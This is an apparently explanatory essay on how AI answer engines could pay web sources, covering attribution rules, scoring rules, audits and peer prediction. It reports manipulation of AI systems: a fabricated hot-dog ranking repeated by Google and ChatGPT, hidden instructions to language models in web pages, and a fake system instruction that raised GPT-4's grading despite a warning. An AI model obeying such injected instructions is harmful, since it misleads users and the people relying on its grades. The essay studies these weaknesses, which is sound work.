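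A linear rule gives each publisher an equal share of the attribution, adjusted up or down by how much closer their document is to the answer than the others' are on average. If the platform also uses every document, publishers always reach a point where no one has a worthwhile change left to make. The proof constructs a quantity that rises by exactly as much as a publisher gains from any change, and because that quantity has a maximum, worthwhile gains must run out. The guarantee fails if the platform uses only the closest k documents, as most systems that search the web do, because a small edit can push a document into or out of the selection and change the answer abruptly. Softmax, a smoother rule that gives every document some attribution but favors close ones, has no general guarantee either. Publishers settled in every softmax simulation that used all the documents, but the researchers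 show that they can cycle through changes without settling when the rule favors close documents strongly enough.

A market can settle without serving readers well. In most simulations, the winner-takes-all rule gave users more relevant answers and citations than the two smoother rules did, but publishers fared worse because they distorted their documents most under that rule. Relevance in the model means closeness, and the model does not represent whether documents are true, so a market could settle with every publisher repeating the same error.

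The rule that guarantees stability can even penalise a source for reporting new information. Suppose four pages report "open", coded as 0, and one careful source, which has phoned the highways office, reports "closed", coded as 1. If the answer is the plain average, 0.2, the steepest linear rule in the model, which uses squared distances, gives each "open" page 23 percent of the attribution and the careful source 8 percent. At the rewriting cost used in the simulations, the careful source would do best against these four pages by softening its report from 1 to about 0.8. Attribution by similarity to the answer therefore rewards a producer for agreeing with the others, even when it is the only one that has checked.

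### An invented championship

Fabrication is easiest when no other pages cover the topic. In 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It ranked him first in a South Dakota contest that never took place. Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, he explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reported that the work took about 20 minutes and that the topic was easy to dominate because hardly anyone had ever searched for it.

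The test does not show that one page could change an AI system's answers about a well-covered subject. But many useful questions are obscure, such as whether a small bridge is closed on Saturday. If no careful source has published an answer, a fabricator's page may be the only one a search can find.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried and failed to take the title with an article about a later contest in Paris. Germain says this is because other pages had by then repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which said it was false. If he is right, debunking the claim helped it by adding to the pages that mentioned it.

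Companies use the same format to sell things. Germain cited a study in which ChatGPT relied on a company's own "best of" list, with the company ranked first, in around 44 percent of searches for the best product of some kind. He gave the figure from memory, so it is only a rough guide. He also found that some answers about health products and personal finance drew on promotional material.

### Google's spam policy

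In May 2026 Google extended its spam policy, which already covered attempts to raise a page's ranking, to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search." Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers.

The policy covers several tactics that pay under the programmes described above. "Scaled content abuse" means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether a person or a machine writes them, and includes spreading the pages over several sites to hide their number. "Scraping" covers republishing other sites' work with slight changes. The ban on hidden text covers content that people cannot easily see and that a producer adds only to influence the search engine, including hidden instructions to the language model like those in the pages that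 promoted the Paris amusement park. Such instructions add no information and work only if the model treats part of a source as a command.

Google's definition often depends on the producer's purpose, whereas the one at the start of this section depends on effect. Purpose is a natural test for a penalty because it spares producers who make honest mistakes, but a reviewer has to infer it from the page. If an otherwise ordinary website reports an invented closure with plausible hours, the reviewer will find little evidence of the producer's purpose.

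Penalties also have to rise with payments. The competitor with a thousand unchecked bridge pages spent $20 and earned $50 at 1 cent per appearance. The scheme would still make money unless Google removed at least 60 percent of the pages before they earned anything. At 6 cents per appearance, the price the reporter's article needs to break even, Google would have to remove more than 93 percent.

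## Scoring a source against what turns out to be true

Google's reviewers often have to judge a page before anyone can say whether its claim is true. In the bridge example, though, the highways office has a log by Sunday showing whether the bridge was closed on Saturday. The log is ground truth, an independent record of whether a claim was correct. A payer who waits for it can pay each source according to how well its report matched the outcome, without guessing the producer's purpose.

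In Case B, a fixed payment for each correct yes-or-no report favors producers who never check, so the payer can instead ask for probabilities and score them with a formula.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a reported probability and the eventual outcome into a number, which the payer multiplies by a sum of money called here the payment scale. If a producer reports a probability r that the bridge will be closed, the quadratic rule gives these scores:

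closed: 1 − (1 − r)²

open: 1 − r²

Brier proposed the quadratic rule, also called the Brier score, in 1950. It gives a report of 79 percent a score of 0.96 if the bridge closes and 0.38 if it stays open. The logarithmic rule gives a report of r a score of ln r if the bridge closes and ln(1 − r) if it stays open, so its best possible score is zero.

A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief always maximizes the expected score. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, since the score does not depend on what other producers do.

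To see that the quadratic rule is strictly proper, let q be the producer's true belief. The expected score of reporting r is

q[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − q)[1 − r²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

The producer's report does not affect q(1 − q). The last term is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the report and the belief, which is zero only when r = q. A producer who believes closure has a 21 percent chance but reports 60 percent loses about 0.15 points on average. For the logarithmic rule, the expected score peaks where q/r = (1 − q)/(1 − r), which also happens only at r = q.

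Small changes to the formula can destroy this property. The linear rule pays r if the bridge closes and 1 − r if it stays open, so producers earn the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Its expected value is 1 − q + r(2q − 1). This rises with r when q is above 50 percent and falls when q is below, so the best report is 100 percent or zero. In Case A, a producer with a 79 percent belief would report certain closure. In Case B, a producer whose check came back "closed" would report zero, just like someone who had never checked. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the linear score as improper "despite its intuitive appeal". The rule that pays for correct yes-or-no answers is proper but not strictly proper, because every report on the same side of 50 percent earns the same.

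All proper rules have the same underlying shape. Suppose G(q) is the expected score of an honest producer with belief q. For the quadratic rule, G(q) = 1 − q(1 − q), a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at 50 percent. Any particular report r has one score if the bridge closes and another if it stays open, so its expected score, plotted against the belief q, is a straight line. That line touches the curve at q = r and runs below it everywhere else, because the curve bends upward. A function that bends upward in this way, or is at least never curved downward, is called convex. A rule for yes-or-no events is proper exactly when its scores come from a convex G by the formulas

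closed: G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

open: G(r) − rG′(r),

where G′ is the slope of the curve (or any supporting slope where the curve has a corner). *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the result to McCarthy, who characterised proper rules for finite sets of outcomes in 1956. Savage developed the idea in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a rigorous and more general version, which appeared in a journal in 2007.

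The shape of the curve also determines how much a check raises an honest producer's expected score. A check replaces the prior belief with one of two posterior beliefs, whose probability-weighted average is the prior. On a convex curve, the average height at the two posteriors is at least the height at the prior, so a check never lowers the expected score. The more the curve bends between the two posteriors, the more the expected score rises.

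### Why surprising claims are expensive to check

The table gives the expected quadratic scores for the bridge.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the prior without checking | 0.790 | 0.910 |
| After a "closed" signal | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| After an "open" signal | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| Average with checking | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Gain from checking | 0.1258 | 0.0058 |
| Scale at which the gain covers a 2-cent check | 15.9 cents | $3.46 |

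A producer who checks earns the same average score in both cases, but a producer who doesn't check scores higher in Case B. Closures are rare there, so someone who reports 10 percent every week scores 0.91, and the phone call can add very little.

Under the quadratic rule, the gain from checking is the average squared distance that the check moves the producer's belief. With prior p, a check that is right with probability a, and a probability s that the check comes back "closed", it equals

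[p(1 − p)(2a − 1)]² / [s(1 − s)].

Both cases have s = 34 percent, so the whole difference comes from the numerator. Its square root is 0.168 in Case A and 0.036 in Case B, a ratio of less than five, which becomes almost 22 when squared. The rarity of closures and the unreliability of the check both contribute. Lowering only the prior from 30 to 10 percent would raise the required scale from 16 to 57 cents, and lowering only the check's reliability from 90 to 70 percent would raise it to 69 cents. Lowering both raises it to $3.46.

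That is a poor bargain for the payer, because almost all the money goes to a report anybody could have written. At a scale of $3.46, a producer who reports 10 percent every Saturday without checking collects an average of $3.15, and one who calls the highways office collects $3.17.

The logarithmic rule needs scales of about 6 cents in Case A and 66 cents in Case B, which is a smaller gap. But a producer who reports a zero chance of closure gets a score of minus infinity if the closure happens, and nobody can collect an infinite penalty.

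### Rules designed to pay for effort

In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) look for the proper rule that gives a producer the strongest incentive to check a claim. They assume that the producer either makes the effort or does not, and that the score must stay within a fixed range, since otherwise the payer could strengthen the incentive under any rule by multiplying the scores. For a single claim, the best G is V-shaped, with its point at the prior. Because the curve bends only there, even a small move away from the prior raises G noticeably, whereas the quadratic curve is almost flat near the prior.

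Under the V-shaped rule, the gain from checking is the average amount by which the belief rises above the prior (counting falls as zero), divided by the larger of p and 1 − p. The gain is 0.24 in Case A and 0.04 in Case B, so the scales needed are 8.3 cents and 50 cents. The quadratic rule needs a scale of $3.46 to achieve the same result in Case B.

In one version of the rule, a correct "closed" in Case B pays 50 cents, a correct "open" pays 5.6 cents, and a wrong report pays nothing. A source that always writes "open" is right nine times out of ten and earns an average of 5 cents, the same as one that always writes "closed" and is right one time in ten. The careful source correctly reports "closed" 7 percent of the time and "open" 63 percent of the time, so it earns an average of 7 cents, and the extra 2 cents covers the phone call.

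Under this rule, a report of "closed" means only that the producer thinks closure is more likely than usual. The producer who puts the chance of closure at 21 percent does best to report "closed", and an answer that repeated the word to drivers would mislead them. The rule also pays that producer on the same terms as one who puts the chance at 90 percent. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper rule would make the exact probability matter again, with almost no loss.

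The payer has to know the prior, too. Suppose the payer wrongly believes that bridges close on 30 percent of Saturdays and sets the point of the V there. In Case B, both posteriors, 21 and 4.5 percent, are below 30, so the producer writes "open" whatever the check shows and has no reason to check. The quadratic rule does not use a prior and would still reward the check slightly. Li and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the quadratic rule comes within a constant factor of the best rule for a payer who doesn't know the prior, though their bound of 32 on that factor is loose.

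For producers who cover many claims, they found that averaging the scores can waste most of the incentive. Suppose a producer can make one call about each of ten bridges, which are each equally likely to be open or closed. Each call has a one in ten chance of revealing the answer and otherwise reveals nothing, and the ten calls cost 20 cents in total. If the payer averages ten V-shaped scores, the calls raise the expected average by 0.05, so the scale must be $4 to cover their cost. The calls have a 65 percent chance of revealing at least one answer, so if the producer may instead choose one bridge to be scored on, the expected gain is 0.33 and a scale of 61 cents is enough.

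This works because the example treats the ten calls as a single decision. A producer who could call one bridge at a time would stop after the first clear answer. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) studies producers who choose which tasks to work on, and its threshold rules require several correct predictions where the simpler rule requires one.

### Scoring prose

Web pages rarely state probabilities, so a payer has to turn their text into something a rule can score. *ElicitationGPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) does this using a language model only to summarise texts and answer questions about them. Its test case is peer grading, in which students review each other's homework and the instructor's review serves as ground truth.

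The method starts with a group of comparable ground-truth texts, such as the instructor's reviews of eight submissions for one assignment. The language model lists the points these reviews make, for example whether the proof's base case is correct, and marks whether each review agrees with, disagrees with or doesn't mention each point. The frequency of agreement becomes the prior. The model then marks the student's review in the same way, and a V-shaped rule compares the two sets of marks. For bridges, the group could be the highways office's notices for the past year, with points such as "closed to cars" and "closed all day".

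Wu and Hartline assume that a reviewer knows either the truth about a point or only the prior, and they treat silence as reporting the prior. Under that assumption, they prove that the method is proper if the language model reads perfectly. They also prove that even if the model misreads texts, for example because of a hidden instruction, a reviewer who has not looked at the homework cannot expect to score higher than by saying "I don't know". Such an instruction can change how the model reads the review, but the reviewer must choose it without knowing the truth, and under a proper rule no such choice has a higher expected score than reporting the prior.

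Asking a model to grade the text directly has no such protection. When Wu and Hartline inserted a fake system instruction to raise the grade slightly into student reviews, GPT-4's scores rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though its prompt included a warning about such tricks and an instruction to give them zero.

Scores that are safe from manipulation may still not reflect quality. Across three university courses, the most consistent version of ElicitationGPT produced student rankings that had correlations of 0.63 to 0.65 with those based on the instructor's grades for their reviews. Direct grading by GPT-4 did better in two courses (0.84 and 0.73) and worse in the third (0.43). ElicitationGPT's ranking matched the students' overall course grades better than the instructor's review grades did, but the classes had only 12 to 24 reviewers each. The most consistent version scored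 only the two topics with the most distinct points, to leave out signals that take no effort to get right, such as comments on a submission's length. On a page about a bridge, naming the correct river could be such a signal.

*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this second problem by giving each point its own scoring rule. A computer chooses the values that best match the instructor's grades, while keeping every rule proper and the total within bounds. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the instructor's grades for individual reviews, compared with 0.29 and 0.21 for two versions of ElicitationGPT without this adjustment. The fitted rules were almost flat for points about clarity and sharply bent for points about correctness, so reviewers scored higher for finding errors. The method stays proper as long as the language model misreads each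 point less than half the time.

An answer system could fit a rule to readers' or editors' ratings in the same way. Fitting a language model's direct judgement to those ratings would be riskier. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of scoring a text against a reference text. Language models that graded texts directly agreed best with human ratings, but rewriting tricks that added no information raised the grades they gave in 18 to 26 of 30 tests. Two of these models gave higher grades to texts that another model had written from little more than a headline, a question or an abstract.

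In Xu and colleagues' most reliable method, a language model judges only whether a text supports particular statements. The text's score is its support for statements from the correct reference minus its support for statements from an unrelated one, so generic content that supports both cancels out. None of the 30 manipulations raised these scores. One of the models that were easy to fool as direct graders was reliable in this narrower role. But the manipulations were fixed in advance, and Xu and colleagues recommend testing against an adversary that searches for new ones, as anyone selling GEO services would.

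### Auditing one claim in a hundred

All these rules assume that the truth becomes known, that the payer decides which claims count, that producers can lose money, and that producers care only about the payment. Each assumption can fail for sources on the web.

Most claims never get an official log entry, and looking up the truth costs money. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) notes that hiring an expert to establish the truth may cost much more than hiring several non-experts. The payer can check a random sample of claims, which the paper calls spot-checking. If the payer checks 1 percent of claims and pays only for those, the chance of payment falls by a factor of 100, so the payment has to rise by the same factor to keep the expected reward the same.

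| Scale needed to cover a 2-cent check | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic rule, every claim checked | 15.9 cents | $3.46 |
| Quadratic rule, 1% checked | $15.90 | $346 |
| V-shaped rule, every claim checked | 8.3 cents | 50 cents |
| V-shaped rule, 1% checked | $8.33 | $50 |

Auditing fewer claims saves only the cost of looking up the truth, because the average payment per published claim stays the same. If sending someone to look at a bridge costs $5, auditing 1 percent of claims costs 5 cents per claim. A payer who wants smaller prizes has to audit more claims. With a limit of $10 per audited claim, the V-shaped rule in Case B requires auditing 5 percent of claims, and no affordable quadratic payment is close to sufficient.

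*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) calculates the lowest audit rate at which honesty is a dominant strategy, and finds that adding peer scores to the audits usually increases the amount of ground truth needed. The audits have to be unpredictable. Random audits give producers no reason to check a claim if they can tell that nobody could ever audit it, such as what an engineer said in private last spring. The payer also rewards producers for predicting the record, even when the record is wrong. If a flood closes a bridge and the highways office doesn't log it, a producer earns more by reporting that the bridge is open.

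Rare, large payments cause a further problem for producers who dislike risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that the quadratic rule is not proper for them. Suppose a producer has no other income and values money by its square root, so that four dollars is worth only twice as much as one. After a "closed" signal in Case A, this producer would do best to report about 73 percent, though they believe 79. The payer could adjust the payments to correct for this, but would need to know how the producer feels about risk. A simpler solution is to fix the prize and let the score set the probability of winning it. Any producer who prefers winning to not winning then wants the highest expected score, however they feel about risk. The problem also shrinks as a producer publishes more, since a newspaper with 10,000 auditable claims a year can expect about 100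 audits.

### Who chooses the claims

Producers choose their topics, and easy claims score well. A source that reports only on bridges that never close can have a nearly perfect average, while the careful source in Case B averages 0.916. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores for different forecasters are directly comparable only if the forecasters cover the same situations.

The payer can subtract the score that a public baseline forecast would have earned. In Case B, the baseline would be a 10 percent chance of closure. The rule stays proper because the producer's report can't change the amount subtracted, and the producer can earn almost nothing on a bridge that never closes. Market scoring rules similarly pay each forecaster for improving on the previous forecast. Weather forecasters often measure skill by dividing by a baseline score, which generally makes a rule improper. For the Brier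 score, though, Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from exaggerating fades as the number of forecasts grows.

A baseline exists only for questions that somebody has already asked. If a reporter finds a crack in the bridge's third pier, the payer has no prior for that claim and may not have listed it. The payer could add the claim once the report is published and set a prior from inspections of similar bridges. But doing this for every new claim would also let fabricators choose the claims they are scored on, so the payer would have to audit unusual claims more often than ordinary ones.

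### Making producers pay for being wrong

In Case B, the V-shaped rule pays 5 cents on average to someone who knows nothing, so the competitor with a thousand unchecked bridge pages would earn about $50 from pages that cost $20 to make. The payer can remove this profit by charging 5 cents for each claim entered. An uninformed producer then expects to earn nothing, while the careful source still expects 2 cents for the call.

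The fee also hurts careful producers. In Case B, the careful source now spends 7 cents on each claim, including the call. It is paid nothing 30 percent of the time and 5.6 cents 63 percent of the time, so it loses money on 93 Saturdays out of 100 and depends on the other seven, when it makes 43 cents. A local newspaper might reasonably refuse these terms, while a new site could accept them and disappear without paying.

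A payer could deduct fees from money the producer has already earned, which makes the fees enforceable and lets good and bad weeks offset each other. New producers would then need a deposit or a trial period without pay. Otherwise, some of the money will go to producers who know nothing, though a smaller share under the V-shaped rule than under the quadratic rule.

### Producers with something to gain

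A scoring rule works on a producer who wants a high score, but the ferry company cares more about fares. Suppose it gains $200 in fares if drivers are certain that the bridge is closed, and proportionally less if they are less sure. Under a quadratic rule with payment scale B, it earns the most by exaggerating the chance of closure by $200/(2B). At the $3.46 scale, that is far more than 100 percentage points, so the company would always report certain closure. Limiting the exaggeration to five points would require a scale of $2,000.

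*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) shows how to offset the producer's interest when the payer knows it. The payer adds a compensation rule, which here could be a charge of $2 for each percentage point of closure that the ferry company reports. The charge cancels the gain in fares, leaving an ordinary scoring rule. If the payer doesn't know the exact interest, the paper bounds how far the expert will misreport and how much the decision maker can lose. For example, if the payer thought the fares were worth $150 instead of $200, $50 of interest would remain, and the scoring rule would still need a scale of $500 to limit the exaggeration to five points.

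Almost every producer has a milder version of this problem, because being included in an answer is valuable in itself. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study reporters who earn a proper score and also gain if their report passes an approval test. They prove that when perfect sorting is possible, the best approval test for the payer always gives reporters a reason to misreport. Their main examples are marketplace operators and AI agents that ask for permission to act, but the calculation also fits an answer system that includes closure warnings only from sources confident enough in them.

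Suppose the system wants warnings from producers who believe that closure is at least 50 percent likely. Inclusion is worth 4 cents to a producer, and the payment scale is $1. If the bar for inclusion is a report of 50 percent, a producer who believes 40 percent would report 50, losing 1 cent of expected score to gain 4. Lovén and Tarkoma's solution is to raise the bar until a producer who believes exactly 50 percent would lose 4 cents by reporting it, which happens at 70 percent. A producer who believes 55 percent now reports 70, losing about 2 cents. One who believes 45 percent would lose more than 6 cents by reporting 70, so they report 45. The system includes the right producers, but their reports are inflated, so the answer should present "70 percent" as "at least 50 percent".

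This requires the payer to know roughly what inclusion is worth, and it stops working when inclusion is worth too much. With a bar for beliefs at 50 percent, the payment scale must be at least four times the value of inclusion, so if a warning in the answer were worth $200 to the ferry company, the scale would have to be at least $800. The payer could instead exclude the company once enough audits had gone against it, but this would deter the company only if it expected to earn more from future answers than from the next false one.

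## Scoring a source against other sources

Most claims on the web have no record like the highways office's log to score a report against. But several sources often cover the same claim, and if each checked it separately, their reports should be related because they all describe the same bridge. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that use this relation instead of a record. The payer compares a producer's report with that of another producer, called the peer.

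Suppose two producers each call the highways office about the bridge. Suppose also that the state of the bridge doesn't affect whether either call goes wrong, and that one call going wrong doesn't make the other more likely to. A later section covers pages that copy one another, which break the second assumption. Under these assumptions, the odds in Cases A and B give the following.

| | Case A | Case B |
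|---|---|---|
| Both checks come back "closed" | 25% | 13% |
| Both checks come back "open" | 57% | 45% |
| The checks disagree | 18% | 42% |
| Chance that the peer found "closed", after a "closed" signal | 74% | 38% |
| Chance that the peer found "closed", after an "open" signal | 14% | 32% |

### Paying for agreement

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays a producer a fixed sum when its report matches the other producer's. In the earlier Case A example, which used this rule, two honest checkers matched 82 percent of the time and earned less than two producers who always wrote "open".

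Case B is worse because honesty isn't an equilibrium. A producer whose check came back "closed" expects the peer to have found "closed" only 38 percent of the time and "open" 62 percent of the time, so writing "open" is more likely to match, even if the peer is honest. Someone who never checks and always writes "open" matches an honest peer 66 percent of the time, against 58 percent for someone who checks and reports the result. The rule therefore discourages the surprising reports, which are the ones drivers most need.

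In *Peer Truth Serum*, Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017) identify a condition that must hold for rewarding agreement to encourage honest reports. Producers must have what they call self-dominating beliefs, meaning that each producer thinks a peer most probably observed the same thing they did. Two people who count the customers in the same restaurant at the same moment meet this condition. A buyer who gets a bad copy of a well-reviewed product may not, since the buyer may still believe that most other customers are satisfied.

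### Scoring the forecast that a report implies

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, found a way to reward the surprised producer. The 2005 published version is the field's usual starting point. They observed that a signal changes what a producer should expect a peer to say, even when it doesn't change which answer is likelier. In Case B, a "closed" signal raises the chance that the peer will report "closed" from 34 to 38 percent, and an "open" signal lowers it to 32 percent. The payer treats each report as a forecast of the peer's report and scores that forecast against what the peer actually reports, using a proper scoring rule.

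Under the quadratic rule, a producer who writes "closed" in effect forecasts a 38 percent chance that the peer will write "closed" too. That earns 0.62 if the peer writes "closed" and 0.85 if the peer writes "open". Writing "open" lowers the forecast to 32 percent, which earns 0.54 or 0.90. After a "closed" signal, an honest report has an expected score of 0.764, while a false "open" has 0.760. The honest report scores higher because the rule is proper and the producer's true belief is 38 percent. The same argument works after an "open" signal, so honest reporting is an equilibrium.

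The margin is very thin, though. To make a 2-cent call worthwhile in Case B, the payer would need a payment scale of $14.29, compared with $3.46 when scoring against the highways office's log. The peer's check is wrong 30 percent of the time in that case, which makes it a poor substitute for the log. In Case A, where the peer is right 90 percent of the time, the two scales are almost the same, at 16.4 cents with the peer and 15.9 cents with the log.

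The payer also has to know the table above to turn reports into forecasts, which is difficult for a claim that nobody has studied. Producers also still earn the most when neither of them checks. If both always write "open" in Case B, each earns 0.90, compared with 0.78 if both are honest. Miller and colleagues expected people to settle on honesty anyway, because they can't easily talk to one another or because they prefer to tell the truth.

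### Paying more for rare answers

The peer truth serum of Faltings and colleagues needs much less knowledge. The payer publishes how often each answer has appeared in past reports. A producer earns 1 divided by the published frequency of its answer if its report matches the peer's, and nothing otherwise, so matching on a rare answer pays more than matching on a common one.

If the published frequencies in Case B are 34 percent for "closed" and 66 percent for "open", a producer with a "closed" signal expects

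"closed": 0.38 / 0.34 = 1.12

"open": 0.62 / 0.66 = 0.94.

Honesty is again the better choice, since after an "open" signal, reporting "open" earns 1.03 and reporting "closed" earns 0.94. The best report is now the answer that the signal has made most likely relative to its usual frequency. Faltings and colleagues call beliefs self-predicting when that answer always matches the signal, and they prove that their rule is the only one, apart from rescaled versions, that works for all such beliefs. Producers may differ in how much they trust their own checks, as long as the condition holds for each of them.

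Producers must still start from the same belief, and it must be close to the published frequencies. Suppose that on Thursday a storm forecast raises every producer's estimate of closure from 10 to 50 percent, while the published frequency of "closed" stays at 34. A producer whose check comes back "open" thinks there is a 42 percent chance that the peer found "closed". Writing "closed" has an expected reward of 1.24 and writing "open" has 0.88, so the producer expects to earn more by contradicting the check. These false reports do push the published frequency towards its new level, and Faltings and colleagues build on earlier work about such "helpful reporting". But a driver who reads one of the reports on Friday is told that a phone call found "closed" when it found "open".

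Sources can also earn more for a while by reporting without checking. If everyone writes "closed" while its published frequency is 34 percent, each earns 2.94. As those reports accumulate, the frequency rises and the reward falls towards 1, slightly below the 1.06 that honest checkers average in Case B.

No scoring rule can remove the problem when there is only one claim to score. According to Shnayder and colleagues, Jurca and Faltings showed in 2005 that when two people report on a single yes-or-no question, any rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformed equilibrium that pays more.

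### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

A payer who sees reports on many claims can tell whether two producers agree because they checked the claims or because they gave the same answer without checking. Two honest producers match more often when they report on the same bridge than on different bridges, while two producers who always write "open" match equally often either way. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposed the first rule to use this difference, for yes-or-no claims.

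In the version that Shnayder and colleagues analyse, two producers both report on bridge 1, and one also reports on bridge 2 while the other reports on bridge 3. Each earns 1 if their reports on bridge 1 match, and loses 1 if the report on bridge 2 matches the report on bridge 3. The payer assigns these roles to the bridges at random after the reports are in, so the producers can't treat bridge 1 differently from the others.

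In Case A, honest checkers match on the same bridge 82 percent of the time. On different bridges, they match when both write "closed" or both write "open". The probability of that is 0.34² + 0.66², or 55 percent, so their expected payment is 0.82 − 0.55 = 0.27. For two producers who always write "open", it is 1 − 1 = 0. A producer who always writes "open" while the peer is honest also has an expected payment of zero, because the peer writes "open" 66 percent of the time, whether on the same bridge or a different one.

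The table compares the four rules. Each entry is the expected payment to a producer, before the cost of checking.

| | Both check (A / B) | Only the peer checks, the producer writes "open" (A / B) | Both write "open" (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.82 / 0.58 | 0.66 / 0.66 | 1 / 1 |
| Implied forecast, quadratic | 0.86 / 0.78 | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.98 / 0.90 |
| Peer truth serum | 1.60 / 1.06 | 1 / 1 | 1.52 / 1.52 until the frequencies adjust |
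| Many-claim rule | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

(The two entries of 0.78 in Case B differ by 0.0014, which is why that rule needs such a large scale.)

Dasgupta and Ghosh include the effort of checking in their model. A producer who makes no effort does no better than a coin toss, and one who makes an effort reaches their own highest accuracy, which the payer need not know. It is then an equilibrium for everyone to make full effort and report honestly, and no other equilibrium pays anyone more. They also prove that honest effort is essentially the only equilibrium if each claim has even a small chance of having a trusted reporter who is honest and right more than half the time. The payer doesn't have to know who that reporter is.

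The rule is still a gamble for a careful source. In Case B the payment scale must be about 69 cents to cover a 2-cent call. At that scale the source gains 69 cents on 26 percent of claims, owes 69 cents on 23 percent, and gets nothing on the rest. The payer can reduce the swings by averaging the penalty over many pairs of unrelated bridges. This leaves the expected payment unchanged, but that is enough only for a producer who cares about the average. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) looks for rules with a stronger property, under which honesty gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any alternative does. It concentrates on agreement rules because their scores take only a few values.

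### Answers that come in degrees

The many-claim rule can fail when there are more than two answers and some are similar. Suppose producers can report "open", "one lane" or "closed". Two honest checks both give "open" 50 percent of the time, "one lane" 10 percent and "closed" 10 percent. In another 16 percent of cases, one gives "one lane" and the other gives "closed", because a caller can easily confuse the two. In the remaining 14 percent, one gives "open" and the other gives either "one lane" (8 percent) or "closed" (6 percent).

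Honest producers expect to earn 0.28 under the simple rule. If both write "closed" whenever they find "one lane" or "closed", their reports match more often and they expect to earn 0.35. The rule therefore rewards them for omitting a distinction that matters to drivers.

Shnayder and colleagues correct this with the Correlated Agreement rule. It pays for any pair of answers that occur together more often than they would by chance, so "one lane" and "closed" now count as a match. Honest producers earn 0.35, the same as those who merge the two answers. The rule is still informed-truthful, because producers who merge the answers are using their signals. If the payer doesn't know which answers go together, it has to estimate this from the reports, and the guarantee is then only approximate.

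The condition that makes the simple rule safe often fails in practice. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer grades on 104 assessment questions from 17 online courses. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of the questions with more.

### Why scrambling a report cannot raise its score

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, explain why rules of this kind work. They propose paying each producer the mutual information between their report and the peer's, a measure of how much one tells about the other. Shannon's version is

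I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) · log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of reports, P(x, y) is the chance of seeing that pair on the same claim, and P(x) · P(y) is the chance of seeing it if the two reports were unrelated. If they are unrelated, the ratio is always 1, its logarithm is zero, and so is the payment. With natural logarithms, honest reports have a mutual information of 0.18 in Case A and 0.002 in Case B.

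Other measures also work. The sum of the absolute differences between P(x, y) and P(x) · P(y) is 0.54 in Case A, twice the payment under the many-claim rule. Kong and Schoenebeck show that Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule belongs to this family, and so does Miller and colleagues' method if the payer uses the logarithmic scoring rule.

A suitable measure must satisfy the data-processing inequality, which means that changing one of two related variables without looking at the other never increases the information they share. A dishonest report is such a change, because the producer turns a signal into a report, perhaps with some randomness, without knowing what the peer has written. The report is related to the peer's report only through the signal, so it can't share more information with the peer's report than the signal does.

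For yes-or-no claims under the many-claim rule, the loss is easy to calculate. Let d be the chance that a producer writes "closed" after a "closed" signal, minus the chance that they write "closed" after an "open" signal. Honest reporting has d = 1, and always writing "open" has d = 0. A producer who checks but then tosses a coin for half of the reports has d = 0.5. If e is the same quantity for the peer, the expected payment in Case A is

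0.27 · d · e.

Since d and e lie between −1 and 1, no pair of strategies earns more than honesty by both producers. The only other way to earn as much is for both to swap the labels, which makes d · e = (−1) · (−1) = 1. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no rule can reward honesty strictly more than such a swap unless the payer knows something about the odds in advance. Producers who publish for human readers have little reason to swap labels.

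### A rule that works with four claims

The formula also shows why honesty is not a dominant strategy under the many-claim rule. If the peer has swapped the labels, e is −1, and an honest producer loses money. Mutual information is never negative, so it avoids this problem, but the payer has to estimate the probabilities behind it from a limited number of reports.

The determinant-based rule in Kong's 2019 paper solves this for a small number of claims. With yes-or-no claims, the payer needs at least four and divides them into two groups of at least two. For each group, the payer counts how often both producers wrote "closed" (n₁), how often both wrote "open" (n₂), and how often they disagreed in each direction (n₃ and n₄). The determinant of the group is

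n₁ · n₂ − n₃ · n₄,

and the payment is the product of the two determinants. In Kong's example, two people answer 11 yes-or-no questions. The determinants are −6 and −4, so the payment is 24, even though the two people mostly disagree.

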